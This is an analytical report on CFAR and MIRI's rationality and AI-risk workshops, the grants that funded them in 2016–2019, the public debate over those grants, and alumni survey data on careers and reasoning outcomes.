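MIRI's application page for the AIRCS workshop did not mention hiring. But in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in November 2019, Shlegeris said that he handled admissions to AIRCS, taught there, and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineering roles. Applicants who had seen only MIRI's page would have known that the workshop was about AI risk, but not that one of their teachers might also be assessing them for a job.

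### A workshop that was also a job interview

Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, attended AIRCS as an applicant to MIRI, so he knew about the job from the start. He had applied in 2019 after seeing a post by Shlegeris urging software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply. He passed an online quiz and had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher, who told him MIRI wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding. MIRI also paid him well for a two-day programming task.

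At the workshop, staff asked participants to practice CFAR's techniques on a problem of their own, either about AI or from their personal lives. Arthur did not know how to start on a problem about AI. His main personal problem was that he needed a salary, and the person helping him think about it might also have a say in whether MIRI paid him one. The workshop also included several sessions of "circling", a group exercise in which, as he understood it, people try to notice and describe what they feel. He found it extremely awkward to talk candidly about his feelings in front of a possible employer. On the last day, he had to fill in a feedback form before he knew whether he had the internship.

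A member of MIRI's staff told Arthur to treat the workshop as a place to meet people, not as an interview. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris wrote to him that MIRI did not want to "move forward" with him "right now". Arthur concluded that the workshop had been a job interview, whether or not the staff thought of it as one.

Shlegeris largely confirmed this in his reply. Before the workshop, he had guessed that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately, but he thought Arthur so able that inviting him was worth the risk. The workshop then "made the difference". He agreed that the arrangement was awkward and wished he knew how to improve it. He believed he did warn applicants about it, and that his "level of transparency with applicants is quite unusual".

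Arthur admitted that he might have forgotten a warning. But he had not known of Shlegeris's initial guess and would have liked to hear it beforehand, and he suggested that Shlegeris had made less clear than Shlegeris thought. Both may be right, since Shlegeris could have answered every question honestly while Arthur, who wanted the job, avoided asking the most important ones. Arthur wrote that he never asked what MIRI would want a developer like him to do, because by then it seemed in bad taste to bring up the internship.

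Salamon also replied that AIRCS was "not entirely a MIRI recruiting program, although it is partly that", and that she hoped participants would go on to various careers in AI safety. She stated this purpose clearly, but in a comment to someone who had already attended, when it could easily have gone on the application page.

Arthur's experience was probably not typical. Most participants were not waiting for a decision from MIRI, and one commenter thought the mixture of social life and hiring bothered Arthur more than it bothers most people at such events. The commenter had often seen the same mixture at other rationalist and effective altruist gatherings. Arthur hoped readers would find his account positive overall. He wrote it from memory after five intense days and accepted corrections on several points, but Shlegeris and Salamon did not dispute his main claim, that the workshop had helped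 decide his application.

Announcing a program's subject therefore did not make its recruiting purpose clear. To understand what they were agreeing to, applicants also needed to know who would assess them, for which job, and how much their behavior at the workshop would count.

### Paying people to change careers

In June 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for MIRI's AI safety retraining project, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI would give stipends, structure and guidance to programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI risk work. Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI believed the stipends would make it easier for these people to leave their jobs. MIRI expected each transition to take three to six months. Shlegeris, who managed the program, later described the grants as paying people to study machine learning for three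 months.

The project's only purpose was the career change, and everyone who took a stipend knew that. The project also addressed Open Philanthropy's earlier doubt about how much machine learning CFAR's recruits knew.

A stipend would also be easier to judge than a workshop. A funder could count the recipients who moved into AI safety and ask whether they could have taken the time without the money. In the earlier formula, *p* should be high because recipients were already considering the move. For the same reason, *q* might be low, though a stipend does remove one definite obstacle. Open Philanthropy wanted evidence from CFAR of improved careers, which is much harder to collect because CFAR's participants came to learn about reasoning.

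### The costs that critics had predicted

In 2016, critics of CFAR's new focus feared that an explicit connection with AI would put people off. It did not deter Arthur, although he was skeptical. *AIRCS Workshop* recounts that in his first call he told MIRI's researcher that he was not convinced MIRI's work was important, and that MIRI had a financial incentive to be persuasive whether or not it was right. MIRI still invited him. The organizers also found enough people to keep the workshops going for two years, but free travel to California and, in Arthur's case, the chance of a job may have made up for some reluctance. It is impossible to say how many people saw the words "AI risk" and did not apply.

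There is more evidence for the fear that participants would feel pressure to agree. In one session, Shlegeris compared the computing power of brains and computers to suggest a timeline for advanced AI, then asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought the whole approach was mistaken but did not give his full answer, because he found it hard to put into words and it "probably would not have helped my recruitment either". He did voice other doubts, and a MIRI staff member told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. A participant in the 2016 workshop for AI students, who had also left confused, thought Arthur understood the arguments rather well.

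In Arthur's case, the pressure came at least as much from the possible job as from the subject. Participants at a general workshop could feel the same pressure if they knew that someone there was hiring. If they didn't know, they would feel less awkward and speak more freely, but only because they were unaware of who was listening. Some of the discomfort Arthur described therefore came from knowing the truth, and CFAR could not have prevented it by being vaguer.

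Critics had also worried that an AI safety mission would change how people saw everything CFAR did. Arthur, who had encountered CFAR at AIRCS, thought it used its techniques "only for AI stuff" and wondered why it did not apply them to global warming. CFAR also ran general workshops, but his mistake was natural given how he had encountered the organization.

The lawyer's objection, that CFAR would come to favor techniques that supported its own view of AI, is the hardest to assess. As he expected, the organizers adapted their material to discussions of AI risk. Finding out whether this made the material worse would have required comparing it with a general course, as in the thought experiment with two copies of CFAR.

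Openness about the AI purpose also led to a different complaint. During the circling, another participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. Arthur had hoped to learn what people could do to advance AI safety research, and left without an answer. Announcing the purpose may prevent people from being surprised to find AI in a course on reasoning, but those who sign up for AI may be impatient with the reasoning.

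## The Long-Term Future Fund's two recommendations for CFAR in 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund recommended $150,000 for CFAR in April 2019 and another $150,000 in August. Both sums were much smaller than Open Philanthropy's grants, but the fund explained them at much greater length. The explanations came from the person who had argued for the money.

### A funder who tried to give his actual reasons

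The fund manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, and for CFAR that was Oliver Habryka both times. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), he acknowledged before his recommendations that there were "more publicly defensible" arguments for some of them, but said he had tried to explain the models that drove his decisions. He apologized that some of these models would be hard to follow. He repeated the remark in August.

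Habryka did not say which grants he meant, and an argument that is easy to defend in public may also be true. But his remark confirms that a funder in this field could have two sets of reasons for the same grant and know which set had persuaded him. Readers of Open Philanthropy's grant pages could not tell how closely the published reasons matched those that had led to the grants.

The write-ups give one manager's reasoning, though he drafted them with Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong. The fund's managers voted in a shared spreadsheet, and any of them could veto a grant. The other managers therefore at least accepted the recommendations for CFAR, perhaps for different reasons.

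Habryka also disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, where he worked. LessWrong raised its own money and did its own hiring, and he said he felt no pressure to spare CFAR as an organization. He was slightly hesitant to criticize individuals harshly, because he worked in the same building as they did. This is a reason to give his criticisms more weight than his praise, since someone in his position would be more tempted to soften a complaint than to invent one.

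In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), he said that his latest rationales were somewhat less detailed than before and that he had decided to spend less time on the fund.

### The case in April

CFAR's unrestricted $150,000 grant was the largest of the 21 in the April round, which totaled $875,150. Habryka thought CFAR's introductory workshops had done a lot of good in the past, in three ways.

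Habryka put norms of reasoning first, saying the workshops had helped people in effective altruism and the rationality community agree on what good discussion looks like. His example was Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a further claim that they also disagree about, and that would change either person's mind on the original question if that person turned out to be wrong about it. They can then argue about that claim instead. Habryka thought the technique had improved how ideas spread through the community, how people evaluated them, and which projects received money.

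The second benefit Habryka described was training. Some participants, many of whom already worked on existential risk, became substantially better at their work. The third was recruitment, meaning that CFAR had helped people move from passive membership of these communities to "strong social bonds in the X-risk network". This is narrower than persuading strangers to care about AI, and close to what Open Philanthropy called strengthening connections. Habryka gave no figures for any of the three benefits.

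He thought shared norms might account for most of the value of the two communities, because they allowed members to reason together in a way most groups cannot. He compared them to scientific norms about what counts as evidence, which let researchers build on one another's work.

Habryka gave AI risk as an example of why this mattered. He called many of the early arguments for taking it seriously "weird", and they were hard to test with experiments or data. He believed that they held up as logical and philosophical reasoning, and that good models of technological progress and game theory supported them. But such arguments can progress only if a group of people has the skill and patience to develop them, look for their flaws and discuss them at length. He thought CFAR's workshops had helped to form such a group.

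This argument gives a funder concerned with AI a reason to pay for reasoning workshops even if no participant changes career. It resembles Salamon's 2016 claim that collective thinking was the main bottleneck in AI safety, and the lawyer's objection to her applies to it too. Where experiments cannot settle a question, a community has to rely more on its members' agreement, and people who have learned to take unusual arguments seriously may agree too readily. Double Crux offers some protection, because it requires each person to say what would change their mind. But Habryka gave no example of the community's norms leading it to drop a mistaken argument about AI, which would have supported his claim better than the spread of the technique did.

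He called the workshops' epistemic benefits, meaning their effects on how people form beliefs, "the benefits I care about most". Open Philanthropy supported the same workshops with nearly opposite priorities. It cared mainly about links with effective altruism and the careers that might follow.

Also in the April round, the fund gave $50,000 to the team behind Kocherga, a community center in Moscow that ran its own rationality workshops and wanted closer ties with effective altruism. Habryka had mixed feelings about those ties. He thought that some local and student groups had paid less attention to careful thinking after moving closer to effective altruism, and he worried that Kocherga would too. He therefore saw what Open Philanthropy valued most in CFAR as a possible drawback in Kocherga. But he also cared about recruitment, and hoped the grant would help talented Russians reach the existing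 groups working on the long-term future.

### Doubts about staff and workshops

Habryka was unsure whether CFAR could keep having the same effect. He wrote that all its founding staff had left, along with many other early employees, and he expected organizations to get a lot worse when that happens. He named Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Duncan Sabien among those who had left or mostly left. He had also thought Salamon was much less involved in CFAR's strategy, but after talking to her he added a note that he was now confused about this.

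Lauren Lee, a former instructor who left in the fall of 2018 after about two years, wrote in her own application to the fund that she believed most former employees had left because of burnout. Habryka also noted that, to his knowledge, CFAR had never had enough money to offer high salaries.

He had gathered from recent conversations that CFAR's staff did not find introductory workshops particularly exciting and wanted to improve other things rather than run more of them. He thought these workshops were probably one of CFAR's best ways to have a large impact. He also sensed that CFAR was struggling to attract very able people, which he considered especially damaging because its instructors had to model the skills they taught.

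Habryka's last doubt was about what participants learned. He said the introductory workshops had always focused on personal productivity and achieving one's goals, but the original staff cared strongly about finding out what is true and passed this on through small conversations and the organization's culture. The current staff seemed to care about it less, so he expected the epistemic benefits to shrink considerably if the workshops kept the same focus.

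On this account, the most valuable part of a CFAR workshop was unscheduled and depended on who taught it, so two workshops with identical classes could differ greatly in value. Applicants and funders could not have learned this from CFAR's description of the course. A change of staff could also remove what Habryka was paying for, even if the curriculum stayed the same.

Habryka recommended the grant anyway for two reasons. First, CFAR and MIRI were running workshops for programmers that could focus almost entirely on epistemic rationality. He expected MIRI to pay for these in any case, but the workshops needed instructors from CFAR. The second and more urgent reason was that CFAR was short of money. It had skipped its usual fundraiser the previous fall because it believed it had made significant mistakes over a decision by a panel it had set up to handle disputes in the community. It thought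 asking for donations would be in poor taste until it had investigated and published a statement. Habryka approved of this choice, but he thought there was a good chance that CFAR would have to lay off much of its staff if it received nothing.

The $150,000 grant was partly bridge funding. Habryka chose an amount that seemed large enough to keep CFAR from having to take any drastic step before the next round, and he admitted that he had not had time to understand where the organization was going. The size of the grant therefore reflects CFAR's urgent needs more than his view of how valuable its work was.

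### What CFAR wrote when it asked for money

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published an excerpt from CFAR's application to the August round. The excerpt is one of the few surviving statements by CFAR explaining its purpose directly to a funder concerned with the long-term future.

CFAR wrote that its workshops promoted the norms that beliefs should be true, that people should solve the problems in their lives, and that intuitions and aversions often contain useful information. It designed the workshops to help "potentially impactful people" reason more effectively and to find people who might want high-impact careers, "especially AI safety". As evidence for the second aim, it listed graduates who had gone into AI safety and gave its own estimates of how much it had influenced them.

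CFAR then called recruitment its "most legible form of impact", and probably its most important. The first claim is plausible even if recruitment was a minor part of CFAR's work, because outsiders can count recruits more easily than improvements in judgment. To support the second, CFAR cited a gathering of leaders in effective altruism, who had for two years named finding talented employees as their main bottleneck. This is evidence of demand for recruits, but it does not show that recruits mattered more than better reasoning among people already in the field.

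CFAR expected to run or help run more than 100 days of workshops in 2019, and it gave the fund a purpose for each kind:

- the general workshop would "grow/improve the rationality community";
- the workshops for programmers and mathematicians existed specifically to recruit them to AI safety organizations;
- a training course over four weekends would produce more instructors;
- reunions in the United States and Europe would bring alumni together and enlarge the community.

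In the second item, CFAR told the fund plainly about the recruiting purpose that MIRI's application page for the programmers' workshop left out. But the application does not show that CFAR cared only about recruits, since CFAR put better reasoning first when it described its workshops and was addressing a fund it knew to be interested in existential risk. CFAR thought recruitment was probably its most important effect, while Habryka, who recommended the grant, had written in April that he cared most about the workshops' effects on reasoning.

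### The bednet charity

Habryka found CFAR hard to write about, and in August he tried to explain why in terms of legibility, meaning how easily outsiders can understand and check an organization's work. He took the idea from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. In one example, a government prefers even rows of spruce to a natural forest because the rows are easier to count and tax, though the forest might be more productive.

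Habryka compared CFAR with the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets and gives them to people in poor countries. A donor can easily predict what the foundation will do and check whether it has done it. If it spent a tenth of its money on religious leaders who preached good ethical principles, or on the campaigns of friendly politicians, Habryka would feel that it had broken a basic agreement with him, even if the spending did some good.

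He then imagined a second version of the charity, whose staff do whatever they think best. They might distribute deworming pills one year and fund speculative medical research or political activism the next. An evaluator such as GiveWell, which recommends charities largely based on published evidence, could not look up trials of the charity's method or extrapolate from its record. It would have to judge the staff's thinking and culture. Habryka thought CFAR was more like this second charity. An evaluation of it tends to end with a statement like "I trust the people in that organization to make good decisions."

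The comparison works less well for donors who did not know which kind of charity they were supporting. Supporters of the imaginary second charity would know from the start that its staff might change course. By Habryka's standard, early donors who thought CFAR existed to improve reasoning in general could reasonably have felt that it had broken an agreement.

He thought CFAR should be somewhat more legible, since an organization can be more confident in its results if they convince people with different views. But he believed that most organizations try too hard to be legible. When people are rewarded for doing well on a measure, they learn to do well on it, often without meaning to cheat. Job applicants become good at looking suitable, and charities choose work that will obviously please donors. A charity may also have to keep promises that it made only because they were easy to explain.

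A request for money creates a similar problem, because applicants have reason to supply whatever will improve their chances, which can leave the funder with a less accurate picture than before. Habryka's example was Lynette Bye, a productivity coach who applied in the same round and had published around 60 testimonials, none of them negative. He concluded that they should hardly affect his opinion, because a fair sample of clients would have included some complaints. He preferred the approach of another applicant, who had asked people to write to the fund anonymously. The fund still gave Bye $23,000, partly because he thought she reliably produced small improvements.

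Habryka believed that CFAR largely avoided this game because it did not pursue a single simple measure. But in its application, CFAR emphasized the effect that is easiest to count, chose the examples itself, and estimated its own influence on them. The caution he applied to Bye's testimonials should also apply to those examples.

CFAR's funders were also sending it conflicting signals. In 2018, Open Philanthropy asked for evidence of improved careers, in effect demanding that CFAR make its work legible. A year later, Habryka praised CFAR for resisting such demands. An organization that relied on both funders would have struggled to satisfy them with the same records.

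### Trust instead of measurement

Because he could not evaluate CFAR's plans, Habryka fell back on his confidence in its decisions. He gave four grounds for it:

- he expected Salamon to make much of CFAR's future strategy, and he had learned a great deal from her about long-term thinking;
- CFAR's culture had deep roots in the philosophy of science and in Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings;
- he had made many of his own best strategic decisions at CFAR's events or with their help;
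- several people in the latest instructor training impressed him.

He warned, correctly, that this evidence would probably not convince others. Much of it is testimony from a satisfied participant whose standards for judging CFAR came partly from CFAR itself. The first ground also depends on Salamon's continued involvement, which was one of his doubts in April.

After the April round, Habryka said he would talk to most of CFAR's staff and then either recommend more money on condition of certain changes, decide that CFAR needed nothing further from the fund, or be convinced by its plans. In August, a reader asked whether CFAR's plans had convinced him. Habryka answered that this option came closest, but he did not want anyone to take the grant as an endorsement of CFAR's long-term plans. He was relying on its general ability to make decisions, and he might still attach conditions in future.

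### Why a private donor paid

The fund never paid the August grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism had not finished its standard review of the recommendation when a private donor offered to give the money. The fund then withdrew its recommendation. Nothing suggests that the Centre had objected to CFAR.

Habryka had already finished his write-up, so the Long-Term Future Fund published it on the EA Forum. The fund's website had only a short entry for CFAR, among the recommendations the fund did not end up funding, with a note that the explanation was on the forum. The donor remained anonymous and gave no public reasons. Anyone relying on lists of grants would therefore miss half of the $300,000 that CFAR received in 2019 because of, or at least alongside, the fund's two recommendations.

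### A novel for olympiad contestants

In April, Habryka also recommended $28,000 to give young mathematicians copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. The applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, had oral agreements with the organizers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg to hand out the books as prizes. The application referred to medalists, but according to a later clarification, the books would go to all of the roughly 650 participants, or about $43 each. Yagudin hoped to add a leaflet on effective altruism and rationality, and had contacted CFAR about producing it.

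Habryka observed that a substantial number of the most important people in his community, including some of that round's grantees and some of the fund's team, had joined after reading the book. He thought it taught scientific thinking unusually well, because readers follow characters who form hypotheses, test them and discard them, and can use the same methods to work out the plot in advance. Some of the characters also care deeply about humanity's long-term future and act on that concern.

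He then considered the audience. Success in an olympiad indicates high intelligence and, more weakly, conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants had not yet made major commitments, such as choosing a university, so a new idea could still change the course of their lives. The same argument supports SPARC, but a book costs roughly a hundredth as much as a place at the camp at 2026 prices, so it would need only about a hundredth of the effect per student to be as good value.

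Habryka recognized that such a project could go wrong with minors. He wanted it to respect their autonomy and avoid social pressure, and he trusted the olympiads' organizers to ensure this. A book suits that aim better than a residential camp, since a teenager who loses interest can stop reading. He thought the team was the weakest part of the case, because he did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. It reassured him that Yagudin was working with SPARC and with the people who had printed the book in Russian. As with CFAR in August, a private donor paid before the Centre had decided.

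The book came up again in the August discussion, when Ben West asked about another grant for fiction. He quoted Habryka as calling the book "very likely the single most important recruitment mechanism for productive AI alignment researchers", and asked why *Crystal Society*, a novel plainly about AI alignment, had been so much less successful. Habryka was too busy to reply properly. Another reader, Liam Donovan, suggested that the best books for recruitment may reach people one or two steps earlier, when they are quantitatively minded and enjoy thinking about rationality but are not yet interested in alignment.

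Donovan's guess was about novels, but it would also explain why someone who wanted more AI safety researchers might pay for a general course in reasoning. A course on AI risk mainly attracts people who are already interested in the subject, while a course on rationality can attract people who would be interested if they came across it, and there may be many more of them. Neither Donovan nor Habryka had data to distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that Yudkowsky's book was more enjoyable.

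### The debate over the two rounds

Readers of the April write-ups mostly argued about grants other than CFAR's. One reader went through more than 180 comments and counted four grants that still faced unresolved objections from several people. One of the four was for the olympiad books, and one complaint was that the fund should not pay to print a book that had never been professionally edited. CFAR's grant was not among the four, and the same reader grouped CFAR with the established organizations that larger funders such as Open Philanthropy already supported.

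In April, some readers also objected more generally that an applicant's chances seemed to depend too much on knowing a fund manager. Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written about, though a recommendation from someone he trusted counted for a lot. Relying on trusted recommendations is a sensible way to save time, but it favors organizations close to the managers, and CFAR was among the closest to Habryka.

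In August the argument was largely about CFAR itself. A reader others called Halstead asked which of CFAR's ideas had helped the world. He thought Double Crux was just the familiar practice of finding the premise on which two people disagree. Another technique, "Murphyjitsu", looked to him like the pre-mortem, an exercise psychologists had described years earlier in which people imagine that a plan has failed and ask why.

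Habryka agreed about the pre-mortem and said that CFAR acknowledged the source. He disputed the point about Double Crux, because people often hold a belief without having set out premises for it, and the technique requires both sides to find a claim that would change their minds. But his main answer was that CFAR is chiefly a school, which adapts ideas from cognitive science and tests which ones people can use by teaching them. This mostly answers the complaint about originality, since a good mathematics teacher doesn't need to have invented calculus. Knowing whether the teaching works also becomes more important.

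The evidence for CFAR's techniques varied from class to class. Habryka described trigger-action planning, in which people decide in advance how to respond to a particular cue, as resting on one of the most robust findings about changing behavior. His evidence was weaker for Focusing, psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin's method of attending to vague inner feelings. He had suggested that it was part of a significant fraction of psychotherapy. Another reader, Max Daniel, guessed that fewer than a tenth of sessions used it. Habryka replied that perhaps 20 to 30 percent included something similar, and admitted that he should stop using the phrase.

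Halstead also asked why CFAR charged for its advice when it could put everything online for free. He thought 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice, would lose nearly all its value if it replaced its website with four-day retreats at £3,000 each. Habryka answered that CFAR reduced or waived the fee for people who could not afford it and who seemed promising or likely to contribute to the long-term future. Those who paid in full helped to cover the cost.

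Another reader raised probably the strongest objection to the grant, because it applied even if CFAR did its work well. This reader thought people could easily learn CFAR's ideas from written material, and proposed giving CFAR a few tens of thousands of dollars to test this. CFAR would produce good online lessons, and a randomized trial would compare people who read them with workshop attendees. If the lessons taught people as much as the workshop did, the fund could reach far more people for the same money.

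Habryka was willing to help with such a trial but expected the lessons alone to have little effect. He had tried hard to get friends to read about the same ideas, but they only became interested through a workshop. Even many committed effective altruists, including much of the staff at the Centre, had first encountered these ideas at CFAR. The reader accepted that getting people to read might be harder than expected, and partly changed their mind. But they still doubted that a dollar spent on more workshops would do as much good as one spent on finding out whether workshops were the right approach. Habryka's reply was based on people he knew, so the trial was still needed.

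Daniel disputed the argument about legibility, writing that if CFAR was a school, it could become legible more easily than a group doing difficult research. Habryka replied that standardized tests had done great harm in public education by reducing variety, because he thought most of the value came from a few exceptional results. Daniel agreed that such tests did some harm, but did not think a school system should be judged mainly by its best results. He also thought CFAR could be open in many ways without standardized tests, such as explaining what it taught and why, publishing attendance figures, and listing the lessons it had learned.

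Habryka answered that CFAR already did much of this. It had published impact reports, a sample timetable and a count of 1,045 alumni. He agreed that this was not enough and said CFAR planned to work on its transparency in the coming months. By then at least one person had strongly downvoted each of his comments in the thread, which he took as a sign of how much CFAR divided people.

Halstead thought a four-day workshop was well suited to careful evaluation. Habryka broadly agreed but found it hard to say what the evaluation should measure, and asked readers for ideas. The choice was harder because he most valued the workshops' effect on how a whole community argues. Researchers could randomly assign applicants to a workshop or a waiting list, then compare their judgment or careers a year later, but both groups would belong to that community. If the workshops improved its norms, both would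 benefit, and the trial might find no difference between them.

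## Whether the programs produced AI safety careers

The argument that rationality programs are a good source of AI safety talent requires that some graduates enter the field (*p* in the earlier formula), that a fair share of them do so because of the program (*q*), and that their later work is useful (*v*). It also requires that a funder could not have found equally good people more cheaply.

There is good evidence that some CFAR graduates went into AI safety. The other claims are much harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from CFAR itself or from alumni willing to answer its questions.

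### The graduates CFAR could name

In its 2019 application to the Long-Term Future Fund, CFAR listed 24 graduates who had decided to work on AI safety after attending one of its programs. Sixteen were at MIRI, three were on OpenAI's safety team, and two were at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Ought (a research nonprofit), Open Philanthropy and DeepMind's safety team had one each.

The 24 graduates are about 2 percent of the 1,045 alumni CFAR had around that time. This may be an undercount, because CFAR told the fund it was listing "some graduates". Even 2 percent could justify the workshops if those people would otherwise have done something else. CFAR put its estimates of its own influence in a confidential part of the application, so outsiders don't know how much credit it claimed.

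Two-thirds of the 24 were at MIRI, so their value to AI safety depends heavily on the value of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about that research in 2016. Only four of the 24 were at OpenAI or DeepMind, the two companies on the list that were building advanced AI.

CFAR also reported that 27 percent of the people at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico had attended one of its workshops. The Future of Life Institute held the conference, and four of the institute's five founders were CFAR alumni, so other alumni may have been especially likely to be invited. Some attendees may also have gone to a workshop after they began working on AI. The figure shows that CFAR was well connected in the field, but CFAR claimed a causal role in the careers of only some of these alumni.

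### Participants who already cared about AI

Some of these graduates might have taken the same jobs without a workshop, because they already cared about AI risk when they applied. CFAR's own research suggests this was a large problem.

CFAR (2017) surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and again, with more open questions, in June 2017. Staff read each person's answers and judged whether their current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. They credited anyone who met all three conditions with an "increase in expected impact", and counted 159 such people among CFAR's 894 alumni, or 18 percent.

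| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| On a path to technical AI safety, without a job or track record in it yet | 28 |
| Other careers in line with effective altruism | 27 |
| EA or AI organizations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR, ESPR or SPARC | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Of the 43 people in the two categories most clearly about AI safety, 28 had yet to find a job in the field. The full AI safety total is unclear because CFAR put people at OpenAI and DeepMind in the same category as people at charities such as GiveWell. The standard for donors was fairly low, at $5,000 given to effective charities or a plan to give 5 percent of income. CFAR also counted 13 people as successes for going to work with CFAR or the two camps, though a funder would also want to know whether those programs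 were valuable.

About half the alumni did not complete the survey. For a quarter of those who did, CFAR had too little information to decide and recorded no increase, so it may have missed some successes. On the other hand, CFAR's staff were judging their own work. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* criticizes CFAR for inventing its own measure, which makes it hard to compare a workshop with anything else.

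Previous involvement with effective altruism or the rationality community was one of the best predictors of success. Of the people CFAR knew to have been involved before they came, 32 percent had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14 percent of the others. Alumni who volunteered for CFAR or moved to the San Francisco Bay Area also did much better. CFAR acknowledged that the most enthusiastic participants might have done all these things anyway.

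In July 2017 CFAR approached 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews, having looked for people whose success it might plausibly have influenced. Two did not reply or did not want a profile. Although the group was chosen to show CFAR's influence, CFAR decided that it had not much affected the paths of five of the remaining 27, or nearly one in five.

CFAR wrote profiles of the other 22, of whom 12 worked directly on AI safety. All 12 had known about AI risk before they attended, and for eight it was already a major focus. Some had collaborated with MIRI on research.

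None of CFAR's 12 best examples in these interviews was a gifted person who had never heard of AI risk before taking a general course and then became a safety researcher. This counts against the idea that general courses produce researchers in this way. People new to the subject might need longer to reach an important job, so a later study could have found some. But the profiles fit better with a more modest effect, in which a workshop helps people who are already interested to commit. This could still be valuable, since many people worry about a problem for years without working on it.

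CFAR also compared its general workshops with its AI-focused programs, such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. It rated each person's increase on a scale from 0.1 to 10 and found that participants in the AI programs gained roughly 3.3 times as much as those in the general workshops. This figure is the average of two estimates. The ratio was 3.7 when CFAR gave full credit for a person's gain to every program they had attended, and 2.9 when it gave all the credit to the first.

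Selection probably explains part of the gap, because the summer fellows had to show a serious interest in AI research to get in. The AI programs still came out well ahead in the lower estimate, which gives a general workshop all the credit for anyone who started there and went on to an AI program. A funder who cared only about AI safety careers would have had good reason to favor the programs that were explicitly about AI. Open Philanthropy had wider aims, so this result was less of a problem for it.

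### What alumni thought they would have done otherwise

In January 2017, CFAR published case studies in which alumni guessed how their lives would have gone without it (CFAR 2017). Patrick LaVictoire thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 percent to about 60 percent, though he did not expect to be especially accurate on such questions. Jessica Taylor had planned to do machine learning research at Google, but she used a workshop in January 2015 to think about her career and decided to work at MIRI. She estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that she would never have joined MIRI without CFAR.

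Scott Garrabrant was already making progress on MIRI's research problems as a graduate student when he attended the summer fellows program. He then finished his doctorate in five months so that he could start at MIRI sooner. He guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken an academic job instead. If he would have joined anyway, AI safety gained six months of his work rather than a whole career. Six months may matter a lot if the problem is urgent, but in a simple count of careers, he is counted the same as someone who would never have entered the field without the program.

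Of these three, Taylor is the clearest example of a general workshop changing someone's plans. Garrabrant's program was openly about AI safety, and LaVictoire attended in 2012, when CFAR still taught it at its camps. But Taylor already belonged to the local rationality community and hoped that her work at Google would have some effect on AI safety, so she too had already moved some way toward a career in the field.

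CFAR chose these people because they had gone on to do important work, and people may overstate the influence of an organization they like. CFAR tried to reduce such overstatement in later interviews by asking what the "counterfactual you" would be doing. Someone who wants to be agreeable can then answer that they would have done valuable work anyway. CFAR also noted that it could have led some alumni away from more valuable work, and that a study of its successes would miss those cases.

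### An illustrative cost per career

Any rough estimate of the cost per career depends on how much credit CFAR deserves. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a total of $2,035,000 in 2016 and 2018. If CFAR deserves 20 percent of the credit for the 24 careers it listed, it produced the equivalent of 4.8 careers, at about $424,000 each. If it deserves 50 percent, it produced the equivalent of 12, at about $170,000 each. Both percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration.

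Taylor's and LaVictoire's guesses fall roughly within this range. But CFAR had picked the two of them as good examples of its influence, so the average for all 24 may well be lower.

The true cost could be much higher or lower, for several reasons:

- CFAR had other income, including workshop fees and gifts from other donors, and MIRI helped pay for their joint programs. The total cost of producing these careers was therefore higher than Open Philanthropy's share.
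- CFAR also produced donors, careers in other causes and perhaps better work by people already in the field. If these are worth anything, the careers in AI safety cost less than the calculation suggests.
- $120,000 of the 2016 grant paid for EuroSPARC. Without it, the two estimates fall to about $399,000 and $160,000.
- Some of the careers probably began before the grants. Taylor and Garrabrant both joined MIRI in 2015, so money that arrived in 2016 cannot have caused their decisions. The grants may also have led to careers that began after CFAR made its list.

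The calculation also treats all 24 careers as equally valuable. If a researcher at MIRI contributed half as much as one elsewhere, counting each MIRI career as half would raise the cost per career to about $636,000 at 20 percent credit, or $254,000 at 50 percent.

Even the highest of these figures, $636,000, might be a bargain if the person stays in the field long enough. Over a 30-year career, it is about $21,000 a year, much less than a researcher's salary, but over two years it is $318,000 a year. CFAR's list records where people worked in 2019, so it cannot show how long they stayed.

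### Whether participants reasoned better

Career counts cannot show whether CFAR improved anyone's reasoning, but CFAR also studied its participants more directly.

The most detailed study is *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015). Keys, a research associate at CFAR, asked people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete one survey about a week beforehand and another about a year later. The first survey was completed by 196 people, 135 of whom also completed the second. The table gives some of the changes, measured in standard deviations. A change of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

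| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | +0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | +0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | +0.19 | Yes |
| Score on a reasoning puzzle | +0.19 | No |
| Income | +0.05 | No |
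| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Most of these questions are about well-being and productivity. Keys said the study did not focus on how well participants formed beliefs or on their impact on the world. Those two outcomes mattered most to CFAR's funders.

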